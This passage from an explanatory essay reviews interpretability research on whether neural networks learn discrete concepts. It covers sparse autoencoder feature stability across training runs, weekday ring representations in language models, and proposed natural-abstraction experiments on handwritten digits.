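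In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues used comparisons of this kind to argue that networks trained on different data and tasks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. They called this the "Platonic representation hypothesis", though the agreement they measured between image and language networks was far from complete. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues built a system that translates between the representations of different text models without needing any sentences processed by both models.

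Agreement between networks about which things are similar doesn't show that concepts are discrete. Two networks could both arrange colours around a circle by hue and agree perfectly about which colours are neighbours, even though the circle has no gaps that divide the colours into separate groups.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles like this for the days of the week. GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B all place the seven days around a circle in calendar order. To test whether the models use the circle, they gave them 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Llama answered 29 correctly and Mistral 31. Moving the day's point to another place on the circle in an early layer changed these two models' answers almost as much as replacing all the activations for that word. GPT-2 also has the circle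 but answered only eight questions correctly, and guessing would get about seven. A network can therefore have the same structure as another but be unable to use it for the same task.

The week is also a human convention, and all three models learned about it from text people wrote. Their agreement is good evidence that similar text produces similar representations, but much weaker evidence about a mind that learned from the physical world in some other way.

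### Splitting activations into features

Looking for gaps between a network's concepts requires a list of those concepts. Most researchers get one by training a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network, on the activations of the first. They don't use the individual numbers in the activations as the list because a single number often responds to several unrelated things.

An SAE has a dictionary of *features*, usually many more than there are activations. Each feature is a direction in the activation space, the same assumption about concepts that the AlphaZero study made. Given a list of activations h, the SAE computes

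z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The list z gives the strength of each feature. The function σ sets most of these strengths to zero, so only a few features are active for any word. Each column of W_dec holds one feature's direction. Multiplying each active direction by its strength and adding the results gives ĥ, an approximate copy of h. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to make the copy accurate while keeping the number of active features small. Some versions penalize active features, while the TopK version keeps only the k strongest.

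A researcher can then read the passages that activate a feature and label it, for example, as "percentage signs". Each feature is a candidate abstraction because its strength summarizes the text and discards almost everything else.

If a network's concepts form a discrete set and SAEs find them, an SAE trained twice from different random starting weights should give the same dictionary. To check this, researchers compare the two dictionaries' feature directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They commonly count two features as a match if their similarity is above 0.7, meaning they are within about 46 degrees. In 768 dimensions, the similarity of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.04, so features almost never match by chance.

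### Training the same SAE again

Early results were encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training gave similar results with two different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the data sample. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found that 94% of features matched between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size.

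Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement using TopK SAEs and larger dictionaries. They trained both SAEs on the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. For Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of about 33,000 features matched, and for Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,000 did. Their test was stricter than most because two features had to match in both the direction the SAE uses to detect them and the direction it uses to rebuild the activations.

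Additional runs found some of the missing features, but slowly. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a dictionary still appeared in no other dictionary. Many of these were easy to interpret. For example, one feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automated test, although the other run had no similar feature. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but shouldn't be taken as a complete list of the features a model uses.

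In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features reappeared across runs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. But about 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs and about 10% in at most 5%, with relatively few near the middle of the range.

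The stable features also mattered more to GPT-2's predictions. Deleting them did far more damage than deleting unstable features, which barely changed the predictions even though the researchers deleted four times as many to allow for how rarely they are active. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words or to punctuation, while stable features more often responded to phrases or broader meanings. Automated descriptions mentioned a "substring" for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones.

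This result is more favorable to the discreteness claim than the headline figures from Paulo and Belrose, because a large part of the dictionary, including most of what matters for prediction, recurs nearly every time. However, all these networks are small by current standards, and Paulo and Belrose found that the share of matching features tends to fall as models and dictionaries grow.

### How much depends on the tool

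Some of the instability clearly comes from the SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues trained several types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2 and compared how well they reproduced that layer's activations. In the table, "stable" features reappear in at least 95% of runs and "unstable" ones in at most 5%.

| Type of SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
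| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

JumpReLU, a type of SAE that learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, reproduces the activations as well as TopK with 80 active features, but TopK has three times as many unstable features. The network is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. That difference also helps explain why the early studies, which used older types of SAE and smaller dictionaries, found more agreement.

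More training doesn't remove the instability, though. In the main TopK set-up, the share of unstable features fell at first but levelled off at about 8%, even after training on ten billion tokens.

When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, the stable features largely disappeared, so stable features in the trained network must depend on something it learned. Automated descriptions of the random network's features often still scored well, so being able to describe a feature isn't good evidence that it is one of the network's concepts.

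### Larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested whether some dictionary size lets an SAE find the right features. They looked for *canonical* units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones.

The smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller SAE generally made its reconstructions of the activations more accurate, so the features carried information it had missed. Adding a feature that already had a close match usually made the reconstructions worse, because they then included the same information twice.

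Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in a smaller one. The toy gear with four speeds and two temperatures shows how this can happen. A dictionary can have a feature for each speed and each temperature, six in all, with two active at a time. Or it can have a feature for each combination, such as "fast and cold", which makes eight features with one active at a time. Both dictionaries describe the gear perfectly. Training pushes an SAE with a large enough dictionary toward the eight combinations, because it rewards using fewer features at once.

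Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training another SAE on the feature directions. It described each of 49,152 features using about four pieces from a list of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, contained pieces for scientists, famous people and Germany, but also one for words beginning with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's pieces picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. But the pieces explained only 55% of the variation among feature directions.

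This means that training a larger SAE won't by itself reveal a canonical list, but discreteness doesn't require one. A discrete set can contain both "scientist" and "Einstein", just as it can contain both "dog" and the name of a breed. The more serious problem is that an SAE's features can change from speeds to combinations of speed and temperature with the size of the dictionary and how strongly the researcher limits active features, so the SAE can't show which of these concepts the network uses.

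### What unstable features can show

A feature might fail to reappear because the network has discrete concepts that the SAE can't find reliably, or because the concept is continuous and has no preferred place to divide it.

Gerasimov and colleagues demonstrated the first possibility with artificial data. They created 100 features in a space of 32 dimensions, 80 of them pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Because all 100 features were discrete by construction, the instability came entirely from the SAEs.

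They think something similar happens in GPT-2, because the unstable features from different runs occupy much the same region of the activation space even though the individual directions differ. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run did nearly as well on another. But this region is large. Unstable features use about 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, by the researchers' measure of how widely the directions spread, compared with about 80% for stable ones. Finding the same broad region twice is much weaker evidence of shared concepts than finding the same directions. The researchers acknowledge that their artificial example doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real network arises this way.

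*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) argues for the other possibility. A *manifold* here is a curved shape, such as a ring or a bent sheet, along which the activations move as a concept changes value. For example, the activations might move around a ring as hue changes. One SAE could cover the ring with features pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with features at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can reproduce every hue exactly by adding suitable amounts of two neighbouring features. But each feature is 60° from the nearest one in the other set, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no feature in one set matches a feature in the other.

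Instability can therefore occur whether the underlying concepts are discrete or continuous, and so can stability. If each SAE covers the ring with four evenly spaced features, no feature can be more than 45 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the other SAE. Every feature then counts as a match at the 0.7 threshold, even though each SAE's starting point on the ring is arbitrary.

The threshold is also looser than the gap-based reading of discreteness requires. Suppose two features are each active on 1% of words, always at the same strength, and 70% of the words that activate one also activate the other. Their activations then have a cosine similarity of 0.7. On the corrected distance scale, where 0 means equivalent and 1 means independent, they are 0.64 apart, much too far to count as one abstraction. With 99% overlap, the distance would be 0.055. These figures are for activations, and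 most of the studies compare directions instead, but Leask and colleagues found that the two measures track each other closely at similarities above 0.5.

A stricter threshold would help separate the two cases. With eight features on the ring, all match at 0.7, but only about half do at 0.98. Features for separate concepts should keep matching if the SAE finds their directions accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues did find fewer stable features at stricter thresholds, for every type of SAE they compared. But small training errors would have the same effect, so we can't tell from this how many of the stable features have gaps around them.

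### Curves inside networks

Engels and colleagues' definition can distinguish some curved concepts from combinations of simpler ones. They call a feature with several dimensions *reducible* if one can rotate it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. Location is reducible because latitude and longitude are roughly independent. A ring is not reducible, because its coordinates constrain each other. On a ring of radius 1, a point at the far right must have height 0, while a point midway between left and right must have height 1 or −1.

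The definition doesn't distinguish speed and temperature from their blends, though, because any two blends at right angles are independent if they follow bell curves. In practice, independence is a matter of degree, so the researchers score features on how reducible they are. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features, the group for weekdays ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th on a score that favours irreducible shapes.

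Alexander Modell and colleagues gave a formal account of such curves in 2025, relating the geometry of the activations to the structure of the concept. Bhalla and colleagues looked for the curves in Llama 3.1 8B by giving it sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as a temperature, an age or a year. The activations followed smooth curves or surfaces. Moving the activations along a curve changed the model's output smoothly, for example from one weekday to the next.

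They then trained five types of SAE on the same layer. The SAEs spread each curve across many overlapping features, each active along only part of it, and none used the smallest group of features sufficient to represent the curve. To represent years, most SAEs had some features that responded to the final digit, and so became active once every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. Ten features of each kind are enough to identify any year in a century. This encodes years efficiently, even though years that share a final digit don't form a natural kind.

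If temperature is a single natural abstraction, we would expect a network to represent it with one smooth curve, so finding such a curve is consistent with the discreteness claim. The claim would be in doubt only if the network also represented many slightly different variables as separate concepts, such as "above 25 °C" and "above 26 °C", or if different networks represented different blends of temperature and something else, and studies of a single curve don't test either possibility.

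### Between Monday and Tuesday

If weekday activations filled the ring evenly, people could divide it into days at slightly different points and get slightly different concepts of Monday, as they can with "hot". Engels and colleagues found no activations between neighbouring days in ordinary text. But when they gave Mistral phrases such as "very late on Monday", the activations moved a little towards Tuesday. They took this as evidence that the ring can represent time continuously.

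Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this interpretation in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They averaged the activations for each weekday, drew a smooth ring through the seven averages, and gradually moved the activations around it in an early layer. The model's later activations and its output hardly changed while the early activations were near a weekday's average, then changed quickly as they crossed from one day to the next. When they intervened in a late layer, the change was much smoother. A smooth change in output like the one Bhalla and colleagues observed may therefore depend on where in the network one intervenes.

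They also measured how strongly small changes to activations in the early layer affect a late layer. The effect was weakest near the seven days of the week. These regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel, with higher sensitivity between them. Earlier research had found that activations from normal text tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity, so this pattern suggests that the network doesn't normally use the spaces between the days.

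The researchers then looked for anything that might fill those spaces. Their main results, from Llama, cover three possibilities:

- **Time of day.** Adding a clock time moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. If the ring worked like a clock, moving halfway to the next day should change the time by about twelve hours. It changed the hour the model predicted by about a minute. An equally large push in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but elsewhere.
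- **Uncertainty.** For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations moved inwards along one day's spoke, towards the centre of the ring. They didn't move around it towards the other day.
- **Ordinary text.** In nearly 50,000 short excerpts from web pages, activations for the same weekday were widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which moved all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this shared movement, the typical scatter within a day was 0.23 times the ring's radius, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days.

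This is some of the most direct evidence of gaps inside a network. So few activations lie between Monday and Tuesday that the exact position of the border hardly matters, as with the voltages in a computer chip. However, part of the step-like pattern comes from the model's tendency to predict weekday names, although some of it remained after the researchers removed those words from the output. They also note that no one fully understands why some regions have low sensitivity.

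The larger limitation is that weekdays were discrete before any network learned them. People use seven names, and no day is partly Monday and partly Tuesday. The experiment shows that a ring-shaped arrangement can hide a discrete concept, but it doesn't show that networks create gaps where the world or the language has none. Gupta and colleagues suggest testing colour next, which would be much more informative because hues vary smoothly. If the activations still clustered around "blue" and "green", researchers would need to compare networks trained on different languages to find out whether the clusters came from the colours or the words.

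### The agenda's own experiments

The experiments above examined whatever features or curves the network had learned, without using the agenda's theory to choose what to measure. None of them computed a natural latent. Wentworth's 2022 attempts to compute natural abstractions were more direct tests. They failed in the Game of Life and went better in an image-generating network.

The failure in the Game of Life is hard to interpret. Jeffery Andrade's attempt there didn't work either, but people who watch the game quickly recognise objects such as gliders, so an algorithm that finds nothing useful may be a poor algorithm. The image-network attempt looked only for "local" natural abstractions, and it had no write-up, so other researchers couldn't check what counted as success. Wentworth also ran some fairly simple checks that year on networks trained on handwritten digits, but these concerned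 information at a distance, not redundancy.

Chan, Lang and Jenner proposed a more detailed experiment in 2023. It would use MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which each image has 784 pixels, and look for the minimal latent variable of the images:

1. Train a model that assigns a realistic probability to every possible image, then leave it fixed.
2. Start with a summary Λ that keeps the whole image. This is trivially a mediator.
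3. Gradually reduce the entropy of Λ while keeping each pixel nearly independent of the others given Λ. In symbols, I(Xi; X≠i | Λ) must stay close to zero for all 784 pixels.

The hope is that Λ will contain the digit's value and the writing style, and little else. If someone knows that an image shows a 6 in a particular style, seeing the top half should tell them almost nothing more about the bottom half. The reviewers suggested a second test, which resamples an image pixel by pixel to see whether the same information survives. A 6 should remain a 6 in roughly the same style, while accidental details disappear. In a variation that uses images of only one digit, Λ should contain only the style.

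If Λ sorted the images in a way that people recognise, and the resampled images preserved the same information, this would be good evidence that the definitions pick out human concepts. If Λ kept a jumble of unrelated details, or the two methods gave different results, that would count against them. But the reviewers said the experiment could fail even if the theory is right, because Λ might hold the right information in an unreadable form, the model might give high probability to images that look nothing like digits, or the calculations might be too difficult. A success would therefore be more informative than a failure. Wentworth liked the proposal, but said he was mainly running experiments to guide his own thinking.

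The digit's value would be a demanding test of strong redundancy, because the right half of a 3 can look just like the right half of an 8. If all ten digits are equally common and the right half can't distinguish a 3 from an 8, it leaves an average of 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the digit, even if it identifies the others perfectly. This problem doesn't arise for the minimal latent, which only has to be recoverable when a single pixel is missing.

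Even a clear success would be little evidence about whether concepts are discrete. Λ would contain both the slant of the writing and the stroke thickness, and so every blend of the two, just as the natural latent of the gear contained both speed and temperature. Repeating the experiment with different random seeds wouldn't help much either, because the uniqueness theorem guarantees nearly equivalent results if each run finds a good natural latent over the same parts.

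A better test would vary the parts. With each image as a part, two different digits by the same writer would isolate the writer's style, and two 6s by different writers would isolate the digit's value. Researchers could repeat this for many other pairings, such as writers who learned at the same school or digits written with the same pen, and measure the distances between the resulting variables. Tight groups with wide gaps between them would support the discreteness claim. If small changes in the pairing produced small changes in the variable all the way from one group to another, that would be evidence of a continuum.
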